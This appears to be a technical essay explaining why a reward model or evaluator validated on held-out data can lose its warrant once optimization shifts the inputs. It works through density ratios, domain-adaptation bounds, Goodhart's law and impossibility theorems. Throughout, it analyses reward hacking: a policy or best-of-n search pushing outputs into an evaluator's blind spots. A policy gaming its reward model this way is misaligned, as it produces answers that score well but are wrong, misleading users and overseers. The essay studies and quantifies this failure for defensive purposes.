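# Why a proxy validated on past data loses its warrant when optimization shifts the inputs

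## What does validating a proxy on past data establish?

In machine learning, a proxy is a quantity people compute in place of the one they care about, because the real one is too slow or expensive to obtain. For instance, chatbot developers want answers that a careful reader would find correct. Careful readers can't check the millions of answers produced during training, so the developers build a second model to predict the readers' verdicts, compare its predictions with a few thousand real verdicts, and then use the predictions to guide training. The comparison gives them good reason to trust the predictions on the kinds of answers it included, but training changes the kinds of answers the chatbot gives.

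Domain adaptation is the branch of learning theory that deals with such changes. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) define it as the setting where the task stays the same but the distribution of the data changes between training and use. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on a person's office mail and then used on the same person's private mailbox. The task is still to catch spam, but private mail looks so different from the training data that the filter may well discard it.

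### The proxy, the policy and two distributions

Let V be the true objective, a fixed function that assigns each input x its true value, and let U be the proxy. The source distribution S is the distribution of inputs on which the developers trained and validated U. The target distribution T is the distribution of inputs on which they use it. As a running example, suppose each input is a question paired with an answer. V is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. U is an evaluator that scores answers between 0 and 1, and any score above one half counts as the verdict "correct". The verdict is wrong on 2% of a held-out sample, meaning labelled cases not used to train the evaluator. The warrant of that result is the justification it gives for relying on U, which is always relative to a stated distribution of inputs.

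For language models, the usual proxy is a reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a model fine-tuned on preference data to score outputs by how likely human raters are to prefer them. The standard assumption, due to Bradley and Terry, is that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where R is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

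*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual steps. Developers train a policy, the model that writes the answers, to imitate good examples. They sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit the reward model to those choices. They then adjust the policy so that its answers score higher. The policy before this adjustment is called the reference policy. The training objective normally subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

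Best-of-n selection is a simpler kind of search that leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws n answers from a fixed policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With either method, S is what the reference policy produces and T is what the search returns, and the search causes the difference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch in the reward model's prediction quality the "reward-model generalization gap".

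### What the held-out test proves

Write err_S(U) for the probability that the evaluator's verdict is wrong on an input drawn at random from S. Nobody can observe this number directly. What the developers observe is f, the fraction of wrong verdicts among n labelled cases. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far apart the two can be:

Pr( |f − err_S(U)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

With n = 10,000, the right-hand side falls to 5% when t is about 0.0136. A measured error of 2% then puts the true average error on S between roughly 0.6% and 3.4%, with 95% confidence. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an open textbook, uses the one-sided version of the inequality and gets about 15,000 cases for a margin of one point. Because the inequality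 allows for the worst possible variance, its margin is wider than the ordinary normal approximation's, which is about 0.3 points for 10,000 cases and an error rate near 2%.

This result holds for any distribution S and any evaluator, however complicated. It requires that the cases be independent draws from S and that the developers chose U without looking at those cases.

The guarantee covers only the average error over S, not the error on any single input, and it doesn't show where the errors lie. An evaluator with a 2% error rate might make occasional mistakes on every sort of answer, or it might be right about everything except one rare sort. For example, answers that cite an invented theorem in a confident tone might make up 2% of S, and the evaluator might always score them near 1.

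These two evaluators would behave very differently under best-of-n selection. Suppose that each answer from the policy has an independent 2% chance of falling into the first evaluator's one blind spot, and that the evaluator scores such answers above all others. With 64 answers per question, the chance that at least one falls into the blind spot is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, so selection returns a wrong answer to about 73% of questions. With 16 answers the figure is about 28%, and in both cases the held-out result of 2% is still accurate.

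Reward models with nearly equal test results can have different blind spots. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, identical except for their random seeds. Their accuracies on held-out data were nearly the same, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on both a summarization task and a dialogue task. Models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen answers markedly lower than the model that had chosen them, which suggests that the models were not just disagreeing over close candidates.

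### Covariate shift, the milder kind of change

The true objective did not have to change in the example. When the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking each input to its label stays the same, statisticians call it covariate shift. In symbols, P_T(x) ≠ P_S(x) but P_T(V | x) = P_S(V | x). Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* contrasts this with concept shift, in which the meaning of the labels changes; its example is that the usual word for a soft drink varies across the United States. If a chatbot's users came to want brief answers instead of thorough ones, V would change and the old labels would be wrong.

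Changes in V can defeat any method. The same chapter describes the extreme case, in which the inputs stay exactly as they were and every label flips, so that all cats are now dogs. No amount of unlabelled data could reveal it. Covariate shift excludes this. Every label collected in the past is still true, and an exact formula connects the old error to the new one. Let e(x) be 1 where the evaluator's verdict is wrong and 0 elsewhere, and let the density ratio w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x) be the number of times more probable x is under T than under S. Then

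err_T(U) = E_S[ w(x) · e(x) ]

because multiplying P_S(x) by the ratio turns it into P_T(x). *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) applies this identity where the shift comes from people's reactions to the deployed model itself.

The formula also shows why the warrant can fail in this mild case. A held-out test measures the average of e(x) with every weight equal to 1. In the best-of-64 example, the blind spot grows from 2% of the answers to 73%, so its density ratio averages about 36, and the error on T is 0.02 × 36, or roughly 0.73. Where T contains inputs to which S gives probability zero, the ratio is infinite and the formula no longer applies.

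A search tends to land on the proxy's mistakes, whereas an ordinary covariate shift, such as moving a diagnostic model to another hospital, has no particular tendency to land on the model's mistakes. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the result that maximizing a reward under a KL penalty exponentially tilts the reference policy. For a fixed question, this makes w(x) proportional to exp(U(x)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so the weight on an answer rises with its proxy score. An error that overstates an answer's value therefore increases its own weight, while an error that understates the value reduces it. How large err_T can become while T stays close to S depends on the divergence used to measure closeness.

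Whether a change counts as covariate shift depends partly on how much the input includes. Dive into Deep Learning describes a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy than before. If x is footwear alone, the relationship between x and repayment has changed, so this is more than covariate shift. But that relationship can stay the same while the mix of applicants changes if x also includes income, debts and whatever else bears on repayment. In the running example, x is the full text of the question and the answer, which is enough to determine whether the answer is correct.

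Human raters may also change how they judge when the inputs shift. Ackermann and colleagues adapt a reward model to a changed policy by reweighting the old preference data with a density ratio. The probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other appears in both the numerator and the denominator of that ratio, and it cancels on the assumption that people judge a given pair the same way whichever policy produced it. But raters who see many long, polished, unfamiliar answers may apply different standards than they did to ordinary ones, or check them less. The labelling rule has then shifted along with the inputs, and the formulas for covariate shift are no longer enough.

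### Reusing a test set is a different problem

Overfitting the test set, which people often blame when a well-tested proxy fails, can happen without any change of distribution. If developers test an evaluator, revise it in light of the score, and test it again on the same cases, they break the second of Hoeffding's conditions. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the danger with a cartoon about testing jelly beans for a correlation with acne. If enough colours are tested, one will pass at the 5% level by luck. Twenty independent tests at 95% confidence have a 64% chance of producing at least one misleading result.

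More data from S solves this problem. If the developers fix a list of 1,000 candidate evaluators in advance, adding up the failure probabilities in Hoeffding's inequality shows that 10,000 cases are still enough to estimate all 1,000 error rates at once, to within about 2.3 points. Revising in response to scores is harder to guard against, but a fresh sample restores the original guarantee. On Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, for example, entrants follow their progress on a public ranking based on one holdout set, and a separate test set, used only once, decides the final order (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019). Reusing a test set also seems to do less damage in practice than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models which did better on a long-used test set also did better on a newly collected one, although the newer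 models had had more time to adapt to the old set.

More data from S does not resolve a change of distribution. With infinitely many held-out cases from S, the developers would know err_S(U) exactly but would still not know err_T(U). Training on unlimited data from S may not help either. Ackermann and colleagues compare the reward model θ° that best fits the reference policy's answers with the model θ* that best fits the current policy's answers. By definition, θ° does no better than θ* on the current answers. In general it does worse, and the gap persists however large the dataset grows. Their argument depends on misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the human judgements exactly. It would not apply to a model flexible enough to represent those judgements and trained on unlimited data covering every relevant answer.

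Answer length gives a simple example of misspecification. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a reward model that has learned from its training data that longer answers are better. Suppose the true value of an answer of ℓ hundred words is ℓ − ℓ²/10, which peaks at 500 words, and S contains only answers of up to 200 words, with all lengths equally common. The best straight-line fit to this data is about 0.8ℓ + 0.07, which is never off by more than 0.07 on that range. At 1,000 words, the line gives 8.07, but the true value is 0. Ten times as much data from S would produce the same line.

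Lambert's *Over Optimization* draws a similar distinction between overfitting and overoptimization. In overfitting, the training and test metrics measure the same task on different data. Overoptimization is the stage of a search at which the proxy score still rises while the true value falls. The policy really does improve on the proxy, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal.

### Extremal Goodhart

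This divergence between proxy and goal is one form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when they are used for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these breakdowns into four kinds. In its set-up, as here, a goal G and a metric M are both functions of a system's state, and a regulator who cannot act on G keeps only the states in which M exceeds some threshold. In the extremal kind, selection on the metric "pushes the state distribution into a region where old relationships no longer hold".

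They describe two ways this can happen. In model insufficiency, the metric is a simplification that works well enough in the observed region, like the straight line for answer length. In a change in regime, the metric tracks the goal correctly in the observed region, but the relation between them differs elsewhere. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. Both cases are compatible with covariate shift, since G remains a fixed function of the state and only its relation to M varies by region.

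In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise, so the winner falls short of its score, but it is still better on average than an unselected candidate. In extremal Goodhart, the winner may not be better even on average, and the failure is harder to foresee. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between the two to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the change in behaviour can come with little or no warning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* names extremal Goodhart as the probable main reason why true quality first rose and then fell under continued optimization in its experiments.

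Lambert considers overoptimization unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model. The statistics support only the weaker claim that a good result on S does not rule it out. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run in which the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy as the policy changed over 100 training steps. The run involved one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on questions with an answer key. The evidence that the reward was accurate on T came from that key, which was applied to all 25,600 answers the policy gave during training.

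## How much can the error grow when the new inputs resemble the old?

Under covariate shift, the error on the new inputs is the old error reweighted by the density ratio w(x): err_T(U) = E_S[ w(x) · e(x) ]. Developers with a held-out test can't apply this formula directly, because they know the average of e(x) over S but not where the errors lie. But they may know something about how far T has moved from S. Domain adaptation bounds combine the source error with a divergence between the two distributions to give an upper limit on the target error.

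A single example can be used to compare the main bounds. Suppose the evaluator is always wrong on one region of inputs, B, and always right elsewhere. S puts 2% of its probability on B and T puts 20% there, so the source error is 2% and the target error is 20%. Within B, and within the rest of the inputs, relative probabilities are the same under S and T. The density ratio is therefore 10 on every input in B and 0.8/0.98, about 0.82, on every other input. A good bound should come close to 20% using only the source error and the divergence.

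### The L1 bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, start from the L1 divergence, which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that S and T give to the same set of inputs:

d₁(S, T) = 2 · sup_A | P_S(A) − P_T(A) |

Their first theorem says the target error is at most err_S(U) + d₁(S, T), plus a term for any difference between the two labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. In that case, the bound holds because the change in error is the sum of (P_T(x) − P_S(x)) · e(x) over all inputs. Since e(x) is never more than 1, this sum can't exceed the sum of |P_T(x) − P_S(x)|, which equals d₁.

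In the example, the two distributions differ most on B, by 0.18, so d₁ is 0.36 and the bound is 38%, nearly twice the true error. The last step of the proof doubles the possible increase by counting the inputs that lost probability as well as those that gained it. Only the gains can raise the error, and total gains equal total losses, so the increase is at most d₁/2, the total variation distance. With this correction, the bound is 2% + 18% = 20%, which equals the true error.

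Ben-David and colleagues see two problems with the L1 divergence. First, it can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. When inputs rarely repeat, two samples share almost no inputs, whether they come from the same distribution or different ones. Second, it includes differences that don't affect the error. If an optimized policy opens every answer with a greeting that the reference policy never used, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and the bound is vacuous, meaning that it allows an error of 100%. But an evaluator that ignores greetings would be as accurate as before.

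### The HΔH bound

Their solution is to count only the differences that could matter to a given class of models. Let H be a class of evaluators, such as all those that one network architecture can represent. For any two members h and h′, consider the set of inputs on which their verdicts differ. The HΔH-divergence is the L1 divergence with the supremum restricted to sets of this kind:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · sup_{h, h′ in H} | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |

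For every evaluator U in H, the bound is then

err_T(U) ≤ err_S(U) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

Here λ is the smallest combined error, err_S(h) + err_T(h), that any single member of H achieves. Call that member h\*. The proof has three steps:

1. On T, U can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where U and h\* disagree.
2. The rate at which U and h\* disagree changes by at most ½ d_HΔH between S and T.
3. On S, U and h\* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

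Adding these up gives the source error of U, half the divergence, and the error of h\* on each distribution, which together make λ.

In the example, suppose H contains both U and the true objective V. V is never wrong, so λ is 0. U and V disagree exactly on B, so half the divergence is at least 0.18. It can't exceed the total variation distance, which is also 0.18, so it is exactly 0.18 and the bound is 20%.

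Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs alone, by training a classifier to tell samples from S and T apart. If the best classifier mistakes a fraction a of the source inputs for target inputs, and a fraction b of the target inputs for source inputs, the divergence is 2(1 − a − b). This is 0 when the classifier can only guess, because then a + b = 1, and 2 when it separates the samples perfectly. In the example, the best classifier assigns everything in B to T and everything else to S. It misclassifies 2% of the source inputs and 80% of the target inputs, so the divergence is 2(1 − 0.82) = 0.36.

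In practice, this estimate is more useful for ranking distributions than for guaranteeing a limit on the error. The bound requires the classifier that best separates the two distributions, because a worse one makes them look more alike than they are. Finding the best one is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers, so the estimate that Ben-David and colleagues use in their experiments is a lower bound on the difference between the distributions, while the theorem requires an upper bound.

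The bound also includes a correction for working from samples, 4√((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m) for m unlabelled inputs from each side. Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that members of H can label in every possible way. The paper's experiments used linear classifiers on Amazon product reviews, with a VC dimension of 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews per side, the correction is about 9.7, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take roughly 420 million reviews per side.

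Ben-David and colleagues left this correction out of their comparison. Even without it, the distance from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews was well above one half. They claim only that the bound has a similar shape to the measured error. For instance, classifiers trained on reviews of product types more distant from clothing made more mistakes on clothing reviews.

### Why λ needs target labels

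Nobody can estimate λ from unlabelled data, because it includes the error of h\* on T. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to measure that error accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. They treat λ as negligible for product reviews, since one classifier that gives positive weight to all positive words and negative weight to all negative ones is likely to work for every kind of product.

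Under covariate shift, V is correct on both distributions, but λ can still be large because V may not belong to H. In the earlier answer-length example, no straight line fits both short and very long answers.

A larger class makes λ smaller, but *DART* (2024) notes that it also tends to increase the divergence, since more pairs of models can disagree. If H contains every possible evaluator, λ is zero under covariate shift and the HΔH-divergence is the full L1 divergence. If H contains only U, no two members disagree, so the divergence is zero and λ is err_S(U) + err_T(U), or 22% in the example. The bound is then 24%, but computing it requires err_T(U), the error it is supposed to limit.

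The second extreme resembles a real danger with reward models. If all the models that a developer can train share a blind spot, they agree there. A search could then move most of its answers into the blind spot without increasing the divergence, and the resulting error would appear only in λ. So a small HΔH-divergence is reassuring only if there is independent reason to think that some trainable model is accurate on both distributions.

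Later work reduces the divergence term by using the fact that U is already known. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the disparity discrepancy, which holds U fixed and takes the supremum over the other model only. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) goes further and compares U only with models that do well on the source data. Even with these changes, we can't tell without target labels whether the class contains a model accurate on both distributions.

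### Real-valued scores

A reward model outputs a score, so the size of its error matters as well as how often it errs. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replace the rate of disagreement between two models with the average size of their disagreement. For a loss function L, such as the absolute difference between two scores, the discrepancy distance is

disc(S, T) = max_{h, h′ in H} | E_T[ L(h, h′) ] − E_S[ L(h, h′) ] |

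If L is 1 when two verdicts differ and 0 when they match, the discrepancy is half the HΔH-divergence. With real-valued scores, it can detect shifts that the rate of disagreement would miss. Suppose two reward models score answers as linear functions of length, with equal scores at zero words and slopes that differ by one point per hundred words. If S is uniform over lengths up to 200 words, the models differ by one point on average. On answers of 1,000 words, they differ by ten. The discrepancy between S and a policy that always writes 1,000 words is therefore at least 9 points. The rate of disagreement would miss this shift because the models give different scores to practically every answer under both distributions.

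For bounded losses, unlabelled samples from S and T are enough to estimate the discrepancy, with an error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size for suitably limited classes. Let h_S be the model in H that best fits V on S, and h_T the one that best fits V on T. If the loss is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, then

E_T[L(U, V)] ≤ E_T[L(h_T, V)] + E_S[L(U, h_S)] + E_S[L(h_S, h_T)] + disc(S, T)

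The first term is the lowest loss that any model in H achieves on T. The second is close to zero if U was trained well on S. The third measures how much the best models for the two distributions disagree on source inputs. The absolute difference satisfies both conditions, but the squared difference violates the triangle inequality. For example, the squared difference between 0 and 2 is 4, but the squared differences between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2.

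The discrepancy bound can be much tighter than the HΔH bound when no model in the class is perfect. Suppose U is the best available evaluator on both distributions and is wrong 5% of the time on each. The HΔH bound includes that 5% three times, once as source error and twice in λ, for a total of 15% plus the divergence, while the discrepancy bound includes it only once. Both bounds still depend on target labels, which are needed to identify h_T and measure its loss.

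### Bounds for one fixed proxy

The bounds with λ were designed for choosing a model from a class. A developer about to optimize against a finished reward model has only one U to consider, and can bound E_S[ w(x) · e(x) ] directly. The resulting bounds involve neither H nor λ, but they are less common in the literature. In a table of 24 groups of results by Redko and colleagues, only three groups multiply the source error by a divergence, and two thirds of the groups contain a term that nobody can estimate.

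The simplest replaces w(x) by its largest value:

err_T(U) ≤ w_max · err_S(U)

In the example, the bound is 10 × 2% = 20%. The error equals the bound whenever the density ratio takes its largest value on all the inputs where the proxy is wrong.

A second bound uses the chi-squared divergence, χ²(T‖S) = E_S[ (w(x) − 1)² ], which is the variance of the density ratio under S. The increase in error is E_S[ (w − 1) · e ]. Since w − 1 averages to zero over S, subtracting the constant err_S from e changes nothing, so the increase also equals E_S[ (w − 1)(e − err_S) ]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the average squares. Because e is always 0 or 1, its variance is err_S(1 − err_S), and therefore

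err_T ≤ err_S + √( χ²(T‖S) · err_S(1 − err_S) )

In the example, χ² is 0.02 × 9² + 0.98 × 0.184², or about 1.65. The square root of 1.65 × 0.0196 is 0.18, so the bound is again exactly 20%. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality here because both factors are constant on B and constant outside it, so one is a multiple of the other.

Subtracting err_S makes a small difference. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) bounds the error from using a wrong density ratio. If we set that ratio to 1 everywhere, which means ignoring the shift, we get the same inequality with err_S in place of the variance, and the result is 20.2%.

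Both kinds of bound are related to a family that Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, derive from Hölder's inequality. For any α greater than 1 and an error between 0 and 1,

err_T ≤ ( d_α · err_S )^((α−1)/α), where d_α = ( E_S[ w^α ] )^(1/(α−1))

As α goes to infinity, d_α becomes the largest density ratio and the exponent becomes 1. At α = 2 the bound is √( (1 + χ²) · err_S ). In the example this is 23%, slightly worse than the bound that uses the variance.

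The 2012 paper also shows that these bounds can't be improved by much. For any source distribution and any evaluator that makes some errors, its proof constructs a target distribution by multiplying the probability of every input the evaluator gets wrong by the same factor and scaling down the rest. The two-region example constructs T from S in the same way. With α = 2 and the example's divergence, the construction gives a target error of at least 18.2%, compared with an upper bound of 23%. Someone who knows only the source error and the divergence must therefore allow for a shift toward the inputs the proxy gets wrong. This is usually too pessimistic for a change of hospital or mailbox, but less so for a search that favours high proxy scores.

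### The KL bound

Developers who optimize a policy against a reward model usually penalize its KL divergence from the reference policy, so a bound in terms of KL would be the most convenient. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *KL Guided Domain Adaptation*, prove one for any loss between 0 and M:

target loss ≤ source loss + (M/√2) · √KL(T‖S)

The divergence in their theorem covers inputs and labels together and splits into a part for the inputs and a part for the labelling rule. The labelling part is zero under covariate shift. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* (2022) gives the full proof, which separates the cases where T has the higher probability from those where S does. The proof then applies Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2).

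In the example, KL(T‖S) is 0.2 · ln 10 + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.98), or about 0.298 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). With M = 1, Pinsker's inequality gives an allowance of 0.386, although the true total variation distance is 0.18. The resulting error bound is about 41%, the loosest of all the bounds.

Pinsker's inequality causes all of this looseness. *Beyond H-Divergence* (2020) derives a KL bound in two stages. It first applies the data-processing inequality, by which two distributions can't move further apart when someone records only a summary of each input. If the summary is whether the evaluator was wrong, this gives

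err_T · ln(err_T/err_S) + (1 − err_T) · ln((1 − err_T)/(1 − err_S)) ≤ KL(T‖S)

Pinsker's inequality is used only in the second stage. Skipping that stage and numerically solving the earlier inequality for the largest err_T gives exactly 20% in the example. A developer who has a KL figure and a binary error should therefore use this version, which takes a few lines of code.

The bound with M doesn't apply to scores with no upper limit. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) uses a weaker condition, that the loss is subgaussian under S, meaning that its extreme values are about as rare as a normal distribution's. This is hard to check for a reward model, because a held-out sample is likely to miss the rare extreme errors.

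### When each bound becomes useless

The two-region example makes some of the bounds look better than they otherwise would, because T magnifies every error equally. Two variations show how the bounds differ. In the first, S and T are as before, but the evaluator is wrong on only a twentieth of B, so the source error is 0.1% and the target error is 1%. In the second, the evaluator is wrong on 2% of S, and T is the same as S except that 1% of the probability moves to a region that has a one-in-a-million chance under S and where the evaluator is always wrong. The target error is then about 3%.

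| | Wrong on all of B | Wrong on a twentieth of B | 1% of T in a region rare under S |
|---|---|---|---|
| True target error | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| L1 bound as first stated | 38% | 36% | 4% |
| Total variation | 20% | 18% | 3% |
| Largest density ratio | 20% | 1% | vacuous |
| Chi-squared | 20% | 4% | vacuous |
| KL with Pinsker | 41% | 39% | 22% |
| KL without Pinsker | 20% | 9% | 10% |

If H contains both U and V, the HΔH bound always lies between the true error and the total variation figure.

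The total variation bound adds the same amount however good the evaluator is, so a twentyfold improvement in the source error barely changes the result. The density-ratio bound shrinks in proportion to the source error, but it depends on the input with the largest ratio, which is 10,000 in the last column. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared ratio, which still comes to about 100. The KL divergence averages only the logarithm of the ratio over T, so it stays at 0.08 nats. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* gives the general ordering KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) ≤ χ², and χ² is at most w_max − 1. Limiting the density ratio therefore limits all the other divergences, but the ratio can still be enormous when only KL is limited.

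With a source error of 2%, the exact versions of the bounds all become vacuous once T could consist entirely of inputs that the evaluator gets wrong. This happens at a total variation distance of 0.98, a density ratio of 50, a chi-squared divergence of 49 or a KL divergence of ln 50, about 3.9 nats. With Pinsker's inequality, the KL bound becomes vacuous at 1.9 nats. Halving the source error to 1% doubles the density ratio limit but raises the exact KL limit by only 0.7 nats.

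A KL divergence of 3.9 nats is not much for a long answer. The divergence between two policies adds up over the words of an answer, so an average of 0.01 nats per word comes to 4 nats over 400 words.

Rare errors are also sensitive to very small shifts. If T puts 4% of its probability on B instead of 2%, the chi-squared divergence is only 0.02, but the error doubles.

Despite these limits, the bounds can be useful in some applications. In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two distributions' probabilities and stays finite however far apart they are. Their method works for any model with a bounded loss, without access to its internals. They report the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The certificates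 hold for shifts up to a stated distance, so the user still has to establish that the actual shift is no larger.

### What developers can measure before labels arrive

The held-out test provides the source error. Developers can learn more about the divergence if they know the probabilities behind the samples. With language models they often do, because they can compute the probability each policy gives to any answer, and from those the density ratio w(x). Total variation is then the average over T of 1 − 1/w(x), counted as zero where w(x) is below 1. Because this quantity lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality applies, and 10,000 answers from the optimized policy are enough to estimate the average to within about 1.4 percentage points. KL can be estimated by averaging ln w(x) over the same answers.

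The chi-squared divergence is harder to measure. It equals the average of w(x) over T, minus 1, and a few answers with huge ratios can dominate this average. In the case shown in the last column of the table, a sample of 100 answers from T has a 37% chance of containing none from the rare region. The estimate would then be close to 0, although the true value is about 100. A sample can also miss the answers with the highest ratios, so the largest ratio observed is only a lower bound on w_max. To rely on the density-ratio bound, a developer has to derive w_max from how the search works.

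If S is a collected dataset rather than the output of a known model, developers must estimate the density ratio too. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) reports that corrections based on estimated ratios can be fragile, with high variance even under shifts that seem minor. Reweighting the old data as a repair has the same problem. According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, if the loss is at most 1, using an estimated ratio changes the computed target error by at most the estimate's average absolute deviation from the true ratio over S. But measuring that deviation would require the true ratio.

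With several evaluators, part of the target error becomes observable. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that the average error of evaluators drawn at random from a collection equals half the rate at which two of them disagree plus the rate at which both are wrong. Running the evaluators on unlabelled answers from T measures the disagreement. The paper bounds the shared errors on T by applying a multiplicative bound to the shared errors on S. If every evaluator in the collection has the same blind spot B, the disagreement is zero and the multiplicative term has to account for all of the 20%.

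All the bounds based on density ratios, including the chi-squared and KL bounds, become infinite if T gives positive probability to even one input that S gives probability zero. Germain and colleagues avoid this by applying the ratio only where both distributions have positive probability. They then add the share of T outside the support of S, as if the evaluators might be wrong on every input there. If that share is 30%, source data alone can't bring the bound below 30%, however low the source error is.

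## What does past data say about inputs it never covered?

Suppose the evaluator U makes no mistakes on the support of S, the set of inputs with positive probability under S, but 30% of the target distribution T lies outside that set. U's error rate on T could then be anywhere from 0 to 30%, and no validation result on S can narrow that range.

Suppose two possible true objectives, V and V′, both agree with U on every input in the support of S. Outside it, V still agrees with U, while V′ always assigns the opposite label. U's target error is 0 if V is the true objective, 30% if V′ is, and somewhere in between if the true objective contradicts U on only part of the outside region. The developers would see the same evidence in every case. The labels on S are identical, so every held-out test has the same result, however large the sample. Unlabelled inputs from T can't distinguish the objectives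 either, because the search follows U and would produce the same inputs whichever objective were true. Covariate shift also holds in every case, since each objective is a fixed function of the input.

Replacing U with a better evaluator doesn't solve the problem, because any verdict on an input outside the support is wrong under either V or V′. An evaluator's target errors under the two objectives therefore add up to at least 30%, so the larger is at least 15%, which is no better than tossing a coin for each input outside the support.

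*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives the general condition, adapted from a result in causal inference. Suppose two labelling rules both fit the labelled source data, the unlabelled target distribution and every assumption developers are willing to make. If the rules differ on the target inputs, the target labels are not identifiable, meaning that more data of the same kinds can't determine them. Developers then need either labels from the target distribution or an assumption that excludes one of the rules.

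The argument holds almost as well when probabilities are tiny rather than zero. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every text some positive probability, so its support contains every possible answer. But a region with probability one in a million under S will be missing from 99% of held-out samples of 10,000 cases. If V and V′ differ only in that region, a test of this size will almost never distinguish them, even if T puts 30% of its probability there.

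### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which general assumptions would rule out such cases. In their set-up, a learning algorithm receives any number of labelled inputs from S and any number of unlabelled inputs from T, and produces a classifier for T. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small λ (some model in the class H is accurate on both distributions) and a small HΔH-divergence (disagreements between models in H are about equally common under S and T).

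By the HΔH bound, a classifier with low error on the past data also has low error on T if λ and the divergence are both small. The theorems show that assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition. If either is missing, then for every algorithm and every pair of sample sizes, there is a labelling rule under which, with probability at least one half, the classifier is wrong on at least half of T.

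Both proofs use threshold classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1, which assign the label 1 to every point below a threshold and 0 to the rest. Two such classifiers disagree only on the interval between their thresholds, so the HΔH-divergence compares S and T only on intervals.

Past data can leave the labels of new inputs undetermined even when covariate shift holds and the divergence between the two distributions is small. Suppose 2,000 evenly spaced points are numbered in order, with S uniform over the odd-numbered points and T uniform over the even-numbered ones. The numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one, so the interval's probabilities under S and T differ by at most 0.001. The divergence is therefore tiny, although S and T share no points. If every odd point has the label 0, the even points might all have the label 0 or all have the label 1. Covariate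 shift holds and the algorithm receives the same data in both cases, but any classifier's error rates on T in the two cases add up to 100%.

The HΔH bound is correct in both cases. If the even points have the label 0, a threshold at 0 classifies every point correctly and λ is 0. If they have the label 1, λ is nearly 100%, because even the best threshold's errors on the two distributions add up to that much. The developer can't tell which value of λ to use.

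**Covariate shift and a small λ.** This time T lies entirely in the top hundredth of the interval. S is spread evenly from 0 to 1, but within the top hundredth it again uses only odd points, while T uses only even ones. The source labels are 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and 1 everywhere else, including on the odd points at the top. If the even points have the label 1, a threshold at 1 is perfect on T and wrong on 2% of S. If they have the label 0, a threshold at 0.97 is perfect on T and wrong on 1% of S. So λ is at most 2% in both cases, and the developer could know this in advance. However, the divergence is close to its maximum, and any classifier's error rates on T under the two labelings again add up to 100%.

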